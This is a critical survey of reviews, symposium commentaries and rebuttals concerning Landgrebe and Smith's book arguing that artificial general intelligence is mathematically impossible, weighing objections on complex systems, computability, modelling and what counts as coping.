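# Reviews and rebuttals of Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe's case against artificial general intelligence

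## The book's argument and who responded to it

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue, for mathematical reasons, that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a hypothetical kind of AI at least equal to human intelligence, unlike "narrow" AI, which does specific tasks such as playing chess or translating text. Many AI researchers treat building AGI as a hard engineering problem. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who specialises in applied ontology, the design of systems of categories for organising data, and his work in that field led to an international standard. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems since 2013 for jobs such as insurance claims and medical billing. They call themselves "fervent optimists" about narrow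 AI and give their last chapter to its uses.

The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* went on sale on 12 August 2022, about three and a half months before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Smith (2023), in *ChatGPT*, gives the date as September 2022, and a publicity page for the book wrongly puts its release in "the same week" as ChatGPT's.

### The argument in steps

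The foreword lays out the argument as a series of labelled propositions. Slightly condensed, they run:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings. This follows from the definition.
2. The only way to engineer such a thing is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
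4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it in software, and an AGI is impossible.

Step 6 follows from steps 2 to 5, so the dispute is over the premises, mostly 2, 3 and 4.

Step 3 rests on Landgrebe and Smith's view that every AI that runs on a computer is a set of mathematical functions that turn inputs into outputs, whether a programmer wrote the functions or a training procedure found them. They conclude that no computer can reproduce the behaviour of something if mathematics cannot capture that behaviour. In their view, faster chips, more memory and future types of AI software will not change this. They also claim that nobody will engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of even a crow.

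Smith has also made this point in terms of training data. According to USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, he explained at a seminar in Lugano that the examples used to train a system must vary about as much as the situations it will later encounter. Engineers can collect such examples for a board game, but Smith holds that this is impossible for human language and the human mind.

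The book's title comes from a corollary of its argument, which is that without AGI there can be no "Singularity". This is the supposed point after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. Reaching it would require an AI able to build a machine cleverer than itself, and at least in the early stages that AI would have to persuade people to help with several complicated projects. Landgrebe and Smith argue that only an AGI could do this.

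Smith and Landgrebe distinguish three senses of "impossible". A thing is technically impossible if today's technology cannot achieve it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if no solution exists, whatever the hardware. Their standard example of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They mainly intend the mathematical sense, but the comparison they rely on is with a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible.

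The comparison is meant to answer the objection that a new mathematics might capture the mind, just as a change in physics might allow perpetual motion. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this would take discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus, that physicists of the rank of Feynman and Heisenberg concluded no such advance would come, and that no proposal for one is in sight. These are reasons for pessimism, but they are not a proof of impossibility like the proof that the halting problem can't be solved.

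### Complex systems and logic systems

"Complex" in this argument does not mean complicated. A laptop and a factory assembly line are complicated, but engineers can predict what they will do from logic and the equations of physics, and the book calls such things logic systems. The weather and the traffic of Istanbul, two of Smith's examples, are complex systems. The book lists seven marks of complexity, which Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, summarises in a review for the journal *Dialectica*:

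- A complex system evolves. Its boundaries shift and its elements come and go, as when electric scooters join a city's traffic.
- Its interactions depend on what the elements are. Mass and velocity are enough to chart how bodies interact in a Newtonian system. In a restaurant the cook, the waiter and the supplier affect one another in different ways, and they can change jobs.
- Several physical forces overlay one another. In the Sun, gravity squeezes the gas, the two nuclear forces take part in fusion, and electromagnetism carries off the light.
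- It is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over its possible states do not predict its future. Averages serve well for dice and badly for a stock market, where the companies and the rules keep changing.
- It is driven: a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature and stays there, while a living body stays warm as long as it eats.
- It depends on context, because the line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving. On a train, a stranger's remark can become part of a conversation between two friends.
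- It is chaotic. Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones, which is why nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months away.

In a 2024 reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith say that a system needs only one of the seven properties to count as complex. A logic system has none of them, and human intelligence has all seven. A system can also change type. A nuclear reactor, for example, is a logic system while it runs normally and becomes a complex one when it gets out of control.

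This low threshold makes step 5 easy to grant but step 4 harder to defend, because step 4 must now hold for every system with even one of the marks. The weather has several, and meteorologists model it usefully every day. Landgrebe and Smith respond that they deny only that anyone can have *synoptic and adequate* models of complex systems, not that useful models exist. A synoptic model is good enough to engineer a system or emulate its behaviour, and an adequate model meets a stated set of requirements.

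So what counts as "adequate" depends on the requirements. A model of a city's traffic may be adequate for timing the lights but useless for predicting when a particular bus will arrive. Simon also takes the phrase to require predictions accurate enough for the task at hand. The strength of step 4 therefore depends on what an AGI would have to do, since that determines whether an adequate model of human intelligence is out of reach.

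### Two standards of intelligence

On page xi of the first edition, Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as an AI that either has a level of intelligence equal to or greater than that of human beings, or can cope with the problems of the world around human beings about as adequately as human beings do. The second condition does not restrict how the machine copes. This fits their reason for setting requirements at all, which is that the people who pay for AGI research want something useful.

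The 2024 reply adds a different standard, which its authors take from the German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928) and call the best available definition of intelligence. For Scheler, an organism behaves intelligently when it responds in a meaningful and appropriate way to a situation that is new both to it and to its species. It must do so suddenly, without trial and error and independently of any earlier attempts at the problem, with a solution that instinct determines. The authors give the example of a parrot looking for food, which can meet this standard. Scheler's definition is therefore closer to what the book treats as the basic kind of intelligence, which people share with higher animals, than to the kind that goes with language.

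What counts as evidence depends on which of the two standards is used. Suppose a machine ran a hospital ward for a year, emergencies included, as well as good staff do. Under the coping clause, that would be strong evidence of AGI, at least for that part of human life, and a machine that did as well everywhere would be an AGI. Under Scheler's definition, the year's record would settle much less, because one would still have to ask whether the emergencies were new to the machine, and whether it had reached its solutions by searching through options or by training on millions of earlier attempts. Landgrebe and Smith reason this way about AlphaGo, the program that beats the best human players at the board game Go. They grant that it plays better than people but deny that it is more intelligent.

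People would often fail Scheler's test, because they solve many problems by trial and error. The test also does not replace the coping clause. The page xi definition joins its two halves with "or", so a machine that met the coping clause would count as an AGI under it, even if Scheler would not have called the machine intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith quote that clause again in their reply, with emphasis, so they have not withdrawn it.

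### Endorsements and reviews

Much of the praise in circulation comes from endorsements that the publisher printed with the book, not from reviews. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh, called the first edition "a highly impressive piece of work". Peter Simons of Trinity College Dublin recommended it as compulsory reading for those who fear the worst about AI, and Berit Brogaard of the University of Miami found it timely and important. Vallor and Brogaard praise the way Landgrebe and Smith argue but don't commit themselves to the conclusion. Robert Hanna, editor of the journal *Borderless Philosophy*, does accept it, and calls the book "formally airtight" and "absolutely convincing" on the publisher's page for the second edition. That edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keeps the core argument and applies it to newer language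 models. Two more endorsers, Kevin Mulligan and Len Talmy, had commented on the manuscript before publication, and Talmy, like Smith, is at Buffalo.

Walid Saba, an AI researcher then at Northeastern University, endorsed the book before publication and reviewed it in December 2022. The review, also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Saba 2022), opens in nearly the same words as the endorsement, calling the book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Saba is persuaded above all by the way complex systems react to whatever acts in them. On this account, no amount of training data can prepare self-driving cars for the road, because the cars' collective behaviour may change the rules of the road. Conversation is similar, since each reply changes the context for the next. Saba is even more pessimistic about language than Landgrebe and Smith, who allow that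 chatbots can work within narrow subjects.

But Saba has two serious reservations. The first is that "never" is too strong, because even if no *known* mathematics can describe mental processes, someone may still discover mathematics that can. The second is that people can build things they cannot model. Saba's example is a LISP program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what such programs will do, for the same reason that no algorithm solves the halting problem, yet they run on ordinary computers.

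The second reservation concerns step 3, the claim that engineering a behaviour requires a model that predicts it. A self-modifying program is a limited counterexample, because it still follows fixed rules at every step, so Landgrebe and Smith could class it as a logic system, and it isn't especially intelligent. But it does show that someone can build a machine without being able to say in advance everything it will do. If either reservation holds, the argument doesn't show that artificial general intelligence is impossible, which makes the warmth of Saba's verdict seem odd.

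Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, also largely agrees with Landgrebe and Smith. In *Why AI won't take over the world*, Gärdenfors (2024) complains that AI researchers' discussions of how to measure general intelligence are shallow. He prefers the psychologist William Stern's definition of intelligence as a general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. In Gärdenfors's view, AI systems do not meet this definition because they cannot handle cases outside the domain of their training. Some of the supporting details, such as the remark that these systems cannot see the person they are talking to, describe the text-only chatbots of the time and are now dated.

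The review's main reservation still holds. Gärdenfors writes that Landgrebe and Smith are "probably right" that most natural systems are non-ergodic, but that they cannot prove it. An insect's behaviour might turn out to be ergodic and fully describable, even though each of its cells is not. This possibility matters for people too, because Landgrebe and Smith infer from the complexity of the nervous system that what it does cannot be modelled. If regular behaviour can arise from irregular parts, that inference needs a separate defence. Gärdenfors raises the possibility only for simple animals, and his overall verdict is favourable.

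The book was also discussed outside philosophy and computing journals. The NCOR Wiki's *WhyMachines* list, kept at Buffalo, includes Alberto Magnani's "The Limitations of AI", from the May 2024 sequence of articles in the magazine *Law & Liberty*, and Matt Duckham's blog *The Hat Cupboard*. In 2023, a reader's essay on the book was a finalist in the *Your Book Review* contest run by the popular blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay's summary of the argument concludes that AGI is impossible "at least by way of computers", a qualification missing from the book's own conclusion.

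### The symposium

The fullest exchange took place in 2024, when the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on the book with an introduction, nine commentaries and a reply by Landgrebe and Smith. The journal is named after Friedrich Hayek's distinction between spontaneous and planned orders. The University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith* describes it as a forum for people who distrust "overly rationalistic and constructivist approaches". A book about the limits of prediction and engineering was likely to be received sympathetically there.

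Janna Hastings, who works on AI in health care at the University of Zurich, edited the symposium. In *In Our Own Image*, Hastings (2024) credits the book with showing how complex human life is. She says that if its argument is right, ChatGPT's apparent intelligence is an illusion and recent progress has brought AGI no closer. Hastings, too, thought that language models were nowhere near human level, partly because they could not do mathematics, but later systems can.

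Hastings says that only the first three commentaries directly contest the impossibility argument. William Rapaport doubts that today's techniques determine what future ones can do, and that an AGI would have to copy human intelligence perfectly. Simon questions whether human minds work so differently from computers, and Stefan Schulz and Hastings ask whether the book has covered every way an artificial system might come about. Emanuele Martinelli agrees with the conclusion and adds an argument for it based on the particular way each organism deals with its world.

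The other five contributors mostly discuss how AI may affect the world whether or not AGI is possible. Ragnar Fjelland thinks Landgrebe and Smith are too confident that AI without AGI is nothing to fear. Robert West asks who owns the technology and who gains from it, and Kirill Krinkin wants new tests of machine intelligence based on cooperation in a shared task. Jana Sedlakova writes about chatbots in psychotherapy, and Maria Hedblom about whether image generators are creative. Landgrebe and Smith reply to each contributor and maintain their central thesis in full.

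Some of the contributors had ties to Smith. Rapaport is a colleague at Buffalo, and the book's acknowledgements thank both Rapaport and Hastings for comments. These ties do not seem to have led them to agree with the book, since both contributed to commentaries that dispute its argument.

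## Whether the impossibility has been proved

Step 4 of the argument is that nobody can build an adequate and synoptic model of a complex system. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2024) points out that this could mean either that no mathematics known today can produce such a model (the "Epistemic Cannot") or that no mathematics ever could (the "Logical Cannot"). Only the Logical Cannot would make AGI permanently impossible, because a new discovery could remove the epistemic one.

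Landgrebe and Smith claim that artificial general intelligence is logically impossible. They mainly have in mind a mathematical impossibility, which holds "for a priori reasons of mathematics" (p. 9), meaning reasons that don't depend on experience. To establish this, they would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, their standard example.

Suppose a program, H, could examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether the program would eventually stop. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the result is "it stops", D runs for ever, and if the result is "it runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong. H therefore cannot exist. The proof rules out every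 program anyone could write for this task, including those that use techniques or languages nobody has invented yet.

Rapaport finds nothing like this in the book. Landgrebe and Smith mostly examine existing methods and projects and argue that each must fail, and their conclusions are often limited to what exists now. They say the central nervous system is impossible to model "using any existing form of mathematics" (p. 199). They grant that mathematicians will discover new types of model, though not the kind that complex systems would require (p. 188). They also appeal to Feynman and Heisenberg, but Rapaport answers that two great physicists can be wrong about what their successors will find, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Smith said of the needed revolution, "We are not holding our breath," in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written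 by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). People say that about things they think very unlikely, which is a weaker claim than the one on page 9.

Rapaport also points out that the book's survey of logics is incomplete. Landgrebe and Smith list three types that computers can handle, and Rapaport names others, including relevance logic, which researchers at Buffalo worked on for some 40 years. The omission is small, but an argument that goes through the options one by one requires a complete list.

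Rapaport is too strict in saying that only a proof by contradiction can show that something is uncomputable. Another form of proof would also work, as long as it covered all possible methods.

### Chaos and computability

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a logical argument on page 198, where they say that even approximate models of complex systems must fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this as a claim about how much computation a model would need. It seems more natural to read it as a claim about errors, and we can then work out what it implies.

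Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. An initial error *e* grows to *e* × 2^*t* after *t* days, and reaches the largest tolerable error, *E*, after log₂(*E*/*e*) days. If the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one, the forecast stays useful for about ten days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more. This severely limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but the model works within that period, and its equations may be exactly right.

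In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) points out that NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. NASA did this even though three or more bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically, and their equations generally have no exact solution that one can write down. Landgrebe and Smith accept that engineers can treat the solar system approximately as a logic system. Simon agrees with them that weather and stock markets are harder, partly because they keep exchanging elements with their surroundings.

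Real impossibility theorems also exist in this area, and they would be the best support for the book's case. Simon cites a 1981 result by the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards, who showed that the wave equation can have a computable starting state and a unique solution that is not computable. Like the halting proof, that result covers all algorithms. But Simon notes that a useful model may not have to answer the uncomputable questions, and engineers routinely use the wave equation. Simon still thinks that the limits on modelling are real and matters of principle, and grants step 4 for the sake of argument. The step is plausible for some systems and purposes, but it remains unproved for the human mind.

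### The appeal to thermodynamics

Landgrebe and Smith reply to Rapaport that the obstacle is not a temporary gap in technique but follows from thermodynamics and the nature of human mathematical ability. Non-ergodic, driven systems whose range of possible states keeps changing "elude mathematical modelling", they write, and they call this a major insight of physics. They also argue that human mathematics can describe and predict only regularities, almost certainly for biological reasons. Thermodynamics was already part of their case in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), and they wrote a new chapter on the limits of physics for the book's second edition to support it.

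Landgrebe and Smith could in principle answer Rapaport by appealing to physics. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of, and an equally general law about models would be enough. But Landgrebe and Smith don't state one in their reply. The laws of thermodynamics concern energy and entropy, and they don't limit what mathematics can describe. The standard methods for systems in equilibrium often break down for driven systems, but that doesn't show that every method would.

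A non-ergodic system can still be modelled mathematically. In one simple game, a coin toss raises a player's stake by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. Averaged over many players, the stakes grow by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply a stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost everyone who keeps playing is eventually ruined. The game is non-ergodic because the average over players does not predict what happens to a single player over time, yet a few lines of algebra describe it. If one of Landgrebe and Smith's seven properties is enough to make a system complex, this game is a complex system with a good model. Their argument would be stronger if it relied on several properties together, especially the changing range of states, but then they would have to give up the claim that one is enough.

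The point about human ability has a different problem. If the limit lies in human biology, it is an empirical hypothesis about brains and no longer holds "for a priori reasons of mathematics". It also might not apply to nonhuman mathematicians, and in 2026 AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that any mathematics a machine does is still human mathematics, but they would then need to show that human mathematics has reached its limit, which is the question Rapaport raised.

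### Turbulence and the word "algorithmic"

Landgrebe and Smith call turbulence one of the simplest kinds of complex system and say that nobody can model it well enough to compute its flows. They suggest that if mathematics cannot model even turbulence, it cannot model the brain. Rapaport replies that people might still find another method that yields similar behaviour, and he asks what turbulence has to do with cognition.

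Landgrebe and Smith reply to Rapaport that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in patterns with turbulent characteristics. They recommend that he read a standard 1,696-page neuroscience textbook, which contains "almost no mathematics".

The remark about blood is doubtful, since blood normally flows smoothly in the small vessels that feed neurons. The remark about electrical activity is more relevant, because that activity is at least part of how the brain works. But it shows only that something like turbulence occurs in the brain. Landgrebe and Smith would also have to show that intelligence depends on the fine detail of this turbulence, rather than on features that a simpler process could share. The textbook is evidence about what neuroscientists could model when they wrote it.

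The other exchange concerns a textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, which Landgrebe and Smith cite for the claim that such systems don't allow the predictions that technology needs. Rapaport found that Thurner, Klimek and Hanel also call complex systems "algorithmic", and promise to refute those who say that such systems "will never be understood". Landgrebe and Smith reply that "algorithmic" here refers to lawful processes in nature, and that the textbook contrasts these with the "analytic" parts of physics. They deny that the word has anything to do with computer algorithms.

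Landgrebe and Smith may well be right about the word, and Rapaport can't derive a computer model of the mind from it. But they also say that people cannot work out the laws of these natural processes and state them comprehensively. This is hard to reconcile with the other passage Rapaport quotes, in which the authorities they cite reject pessimism about understanding complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith don't explain the discrepancy.

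Rapaport also notices that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively. Step 4 is then true by definition, but showing that the brain is complex (step 5) requires first showing that nobody can model it. If the book instead defines complex systems by the seven properties, step 4 needs the missing proof.

### The argument on page 116

The book contains one short argument that would cover all computer models. Landgrebe and Smith say on page 116 that a model can run on a computer only if it corresponds to an algorithm built from a few basic functions on numbers. They claim that any combination of these functions is a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex system. Running the model, they argue, only adds a process to the computer, which is itself a logic system, and this process is not part of the complex system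 outside the computer.

Simon replies that this confuses the thing that does the modelling with the thing modelled. A physical mock-up, such as a small wooden bridge, represents a bridge partly by resembling one. A mathematical model doesn't have to resemble its subject in this way, so a program can forecast storms without producing any wind. Even if the running program is a process in a logic system, it doesn't follow that it can model only logic systems.

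Simon's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The rule is simple, but in general you have to run the game to find out what a pattern will do. Landgrebe and Smith could say that an adequate and synoptic model must give its predictions without a complete simulation. Simon grants that complex systems might then have no such models. But in that case some programs would be complex systems too, so a system without such a model could still run on a computer. I think this is the most damaging objection to the page 116 argument, and Simon concludes that the book's case has to rest on its survey of known mathematics instead.

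In the earlier *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon goes further and suggests that neural networks show several of the seven properties while they are learning. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that reduce its errors. The parameters evolve during training, and the process can get stuck in a setting that every small change makes worse, which Simon counts as non-ergodic. Training can also be chaotic or nearly chaotic, when a slight difference decides which of two settings the network ends up in. Some of Simon's other comparisons are looser. For instance, a language model uses the context of a word, but the book's "context-dependence" refers to a shifting boundary between a system and its surroundings.

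Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system can at most mimic some of a complex system's output. ChatGPT's answers resemble a person's, they say, and that doesn't make ChatGPT a complex system. They are right that resembling something is different from being it. But Simon suggested that these processes *have* some of the properties of complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith don't go through those properties to show otherwise. The reason they give is that complex systems can't be modeled mathematically, which is the claim in dispute.

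### Whether a machine could become complex

Schulz and Hastings (2024), in *What is a machine?*, accept that today's digital computers can't fully reproduce human intelligence. They object that engineers might make something that later evolves intelligence no one designed. They imagine an inorganic civilisation that builds simple self-copying cells, some of which reach Earth frozen in rock or ice and evolve into human beings. In that case, they say, machines already rule the world. They think the story is highly improbable, but a claim of impossibility has to exclude improbable cases too.

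Schulz and Hastings also mention space engineers who study machines that could copy themselves with 3D printers and treat the possible evolution of such machines as a risk to prevent. To cover these cases, they define a machine as a material thing with many specialised parts that serves a purpose and either is an artefact or has evolved from one. An "evolutionary machine" is the offspring of a line of machines that has gone through replication, mutation and survival.

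Landgrebe and Smith call this close to science fiction. They define a machine as a logic system that people plan and build for an intended behaviour, and say this would also be true of any device still to be invented. They add that engineers design a machine using a model whose phase space (the set of the system's possible states) stays constant, while the phase space of an evolving system changes.

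Landgrebe and Smith's definition of a machine settles less than they suppose. If a self-copying artefact had intelligent descendants, they could decline to call those descendants machines, but the descendants would still exist. Their argument about phase space is better, but it depends on how one describes the system. New species change the phase space of a forest if one lists its states by species, but not if one lists every possible arrangement of its atoms. Likewise, a computer's memory has a fixed set of states, but the programs and data in it can take forms that nobody listed beforehand. Landgrebe and Smith need a reason to use the coarse description for forests and the fine one for computers.

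Schulz and Hastings don't say how anyone would build such an artefact or why its descendants would become intelligent. Their objection counts against the claim that AGI is impossible, but it does little to show that AGI is likely.

In *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence*, Kirill Krinkin (2024) accepts that an isolated AGI is impossible and compares the hope of building one to the hope of perpetual motion. Krinkin proposes building "co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence" instead, in which people and machines develop together. For example, machines would find patterns in large bodies of data, and people would interpret those patterns and invent concepts for them. Landgrebe and Smith agree that technology gives people new abilities, but they deny that machines evolve or that people and machines could fuse. In their view, a person uses a computer much as a driver uses a car. Their argument about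 AGI is stronger than Krinkin's, because a partnership that includes a person gets at least some of its intelligence from that person.

### Martinelli's definition

Emanuele Martinelli reaches the book's conclusion through Hayek's theory of complexity. As Landgrebe and Smith report it, Martinelli calls a system complex if any complete description of it must refer to at least one particular entity. Each complex system is therefore unique, while people can copy a simple system any number of times. Martinelli's argument about organisms fits this definition. Hastings summarises the point in *In Our Own Image* by saying that an AI system deals with the world only in general and averaged ways.

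Landgrebe and Smith can agree with this definition but consider it inferior to their own, which uses several properties and the mathematics of thermodynamics. They conclude that Martinelli's view adds nothing and is "a small subset" of theirs. This underrates Martinelli's version, which is less exposed to Rapaport's objection because new mathematics would not make a unique thing any less unique. But even if nobody can copy a particular mind, it does not follow that nobody can make a different one.

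### Tyres and reactors

Two statements in Landgrebe and Smith's reply seem to conflict with its claim that engineers can build a device to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith tell Schulz and Hastings that the tests for a machine need not be mathematical, and that there is no mathematical model of how car or aircraft tyres slow down through friction.

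The two statements fit together if a machine needs a predictive model overall, while measurements can stand in for theory in some of its parts. Engineers can't derive a tyre's grip from basic physics, but they can measure it on wet and dry roads and design the brakes accordingly. This is sensible, but it weakens step 3, because Landgrebe and Smith then have to explain why tests could never replace theory for an intelligent machine. They could answer that tests reveal little about a system whose circumstances keep changing, but that argument is about the limits of testing and doesn't follow from the lack of a mathematical model. Steam engines also count against the stricter version of step 3. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how such engines turn heat into work.

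The other conflict concerns nuclear reactors. Landgrebe and Smith say that no engineered system can run the processes of a complex system, but also that a reactor becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. Presumably they mean that no engineered system can run such processes while working as designed. A runaway reactor no longer works as a machine, and its behavior is unplanned.

Read this way, the statements are consistent, but the first is still too strong. Car engines rely on turbulence to mix fuel and air, and turbulence is the book's own example of a simple complex system. Engineers cannot predict each eddy in the cylinder, but with approximate models and a lot of testing they control the overall result well enough for the engine to run reliably for years. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that an engine needs only the right average behaviour and that intelligence needs much more.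 That may be so, but it is a claim about what intelligence requires, which no theorem about complex systems will establish.

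## Whether general intelligence needs an exact model

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build an adequate and synoptic model of the human brain. Even if they are right, this would rule out AGI only if an AGI needed such a model. Rapaport and Simon both deny that it would, and their objections don't depend on any future advance in mathematics.

### Simulation and partial models

Rapaport distinguishes two ways one system can imitate another. A system *simulates* another at some task if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by any method. It *emulates* the other if it also uses the same algorithm, and perhaps even the same internal data structures. For example, two programs can alphabetize a list of names, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by sorting halves of the list and merging them. These programs simulate each other but do not emulate each other.

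Step 2 of the book's argument is that engineers can reach AGI only by emulating the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport replies that many AI researchers, if not most, want a machine that does what intelligent people do, by whatever method. There is also no generic brain to copy. People's abilities vary, so an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

Landgrebe and Smith define emulation on page 114 as the imitation of one entity's behaviour by means of another. Rapaport thinks this matches his own stricter sense of the word, but the definition mentions only behaviour, which seems closer to what he calls simulation. Landgrebe and Smith do require more in other passages he quotes. On pages 35 and 36, they say that explaining or predicting how mind and body are related would require understanding every cell that contributes to consciousness, and doing so for individual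 people. That may be true, but explaining consciousness is a different project from building a machine that can do people's jobs.

Rapaport also argues that a model can be useful *because* it leaves things out. He cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that someone who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. The physicist Frank Wilczek gives the example of a hot-air balloonist, who doesn't need to apply the laws of mechanics to each atom of gas in the balloon. People act on incomplete pictures of the world all the time, so incompleteness alone can't prevent a machine from having general intelligence.

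Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon, because the only way up is a ladder and no ladder is long enough. The comparison overlooks their view that the obstacle applies to every machine, including any not yet invented, because all machines are logic systems. Rapaport also doesn't offer a working alternative, but he doesn't need one to make his point that the failure of one route does not rule out the others.

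In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a reason why partial models might not be enough. They accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems, and give the example of language models, which get syntax mostly right. But they say that human cognitive behaviour requires the whole system to function. Their evidence is that partial faults, as in neurological illness or intoxication, already impair the brain.

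This evidence shows that a human brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent thing needs a counterpart to each of them. A bird with badly damaged feathers can't fly, but aeroplanes fly without them. Rapaport quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

### Whether "adequate" means perfect

In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith say that Rapaport attacked a claim they never made. They write that the premise that only a perfect emulation could produce AGI "plays no role" in their argument, and they count 33 uses of "perfection" and related words in his essay.

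Rapaport is wrong to say that "adequate" means "perfect" for Landgrebe and Smith. On pages 112 and 113, which Simon quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, they allow for two kinds of adequate model. One is almost exact, with errors too small to measure. The other is approximate, with errors that don't affect whether it meets its requirements.

But Rapaport also quotes page 159, where Landgrebe and Smith say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments. If approximate models can be adequate in general, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why these tasks are different. Their definition of AGI suggests that inexact predictions are enough, because it requires a machine to cope only about as adequately as people do, and people's predictions are inexact.

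Landgrebe and Smith say on page 243 that inadequate models lead a machine to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or to miss a pun. Rapaport replies that people also do these things. A machine that made such mistakes far more often than people would fail the coping clause, but one that made them less often might pass. So the dispute is about how often a machine makes mistakes and how bad they are, and a general claim about complex systems can't settle that.

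Landgrebe and Smith could say that by "inexact" they meant "not exact enough". That would remove the conflict with their definition, but they would still have to say how much exactness is enough. They actually reply that nobody knows how to emulate even a foraging parrot's intelligence "at any level of exactness". If nobody ever could, this would answer Rapaport, because even an imperfect emulation would be impossible. But they say only that nobody knows how to do it now, which is the weaker of Rapaport's two senses of "cannot".

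### The Coping Argument

Simon reconstructs two arguments from Landgrebe and Smith's work. He calls the first the Coping Argument, where coping means getting on successfully in a changing and unpredictable environment. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. There are complex systems that nobody can model adequately and synoptically on a computer.
2. People cope.
3. If human brains are computers, people cope only if their brains adequately and synoptically model some of these systems in their surroundings.
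4. So human brains are not computers.

"Brains are computers" is Simon's shorthand for the view that computations explain human-level intelligence. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which implies that a computer could deal with the weather, markets or other people only by modelling them accurately enough. The same would apply to an artificial system, and Simon states this as a condition for AGI in his earlier review.

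Simon objects that "cope" has two meanings. In the strong sense, people cope if they do as well as they would with adequate and synoptic models of the systems around them. With such models, they could know whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, but without them they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most people who invest don't beat the stock market, and voters sometimes elect con men. Simon concludes that people don't cope in the strong sense, so premise 2 is false on that reading.

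In the weak sense, people cope if they get by. They use rules of thumb that work most of the time, and they arrange their surroundings to make problems easier, as when traffic lights save drivers from having to guess who will go first. In this sense premise 2 is true, but premise 3 loses its support, because computers can also follow rules of thumb and use the same traffic lights.

Simon argues that it is hard to name an intellectual ability that computation couldn't support at least as well as any alternative anyone can describe, though he does not prove that computation can do everything people do. He also appeals to the universal approximation theorem, which says that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and that it covers fixed functions on a bounded range of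 inputs, whereas real environments change. Both points are fair, so the theorem can't settle the matter for Simon, but the dilemma about coping doesn't depend on it.

Simon adds that complexity and chaos do not by themselves help anything survive, since hurricanes have both and are short-lived. Anyone who says the brain's complexity explains how people cope has to show how it helps them.

Landgrebe and Smith respond that they "do not put forward an argument like this" in their book. One reason they give is that humans, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche, because human intelligence can deal with any subject at any place and time. But Simon could delete "niche" from his version of premise 3 without affecting the dilemma. They then accept his criticism ("Very well. We agree") and leave him to repair the argument. They also say, correctly, that a flaw in the argument doesn't make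 its conclusion false, but Simon claims only that the question remains open.

Simon traces the disputed argument to Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 article and says that their book adds support for each premise. The book does contain something close to it. On page 13, Landgrebe and Smith say that an AGI must cope with human reality at least as competently as people do, and that the limits of mathematical modelling make this impossible. In 2026 they again argued that the models needed for cognition in complex environments are unobtainable, while the brain can respond adequately "without any preparation". These passages are about machines and Simon's conclusion is about brains, but both arguments assume that a computer can cope only by having such models. Simon's dilemma casts doubt on that assumption.

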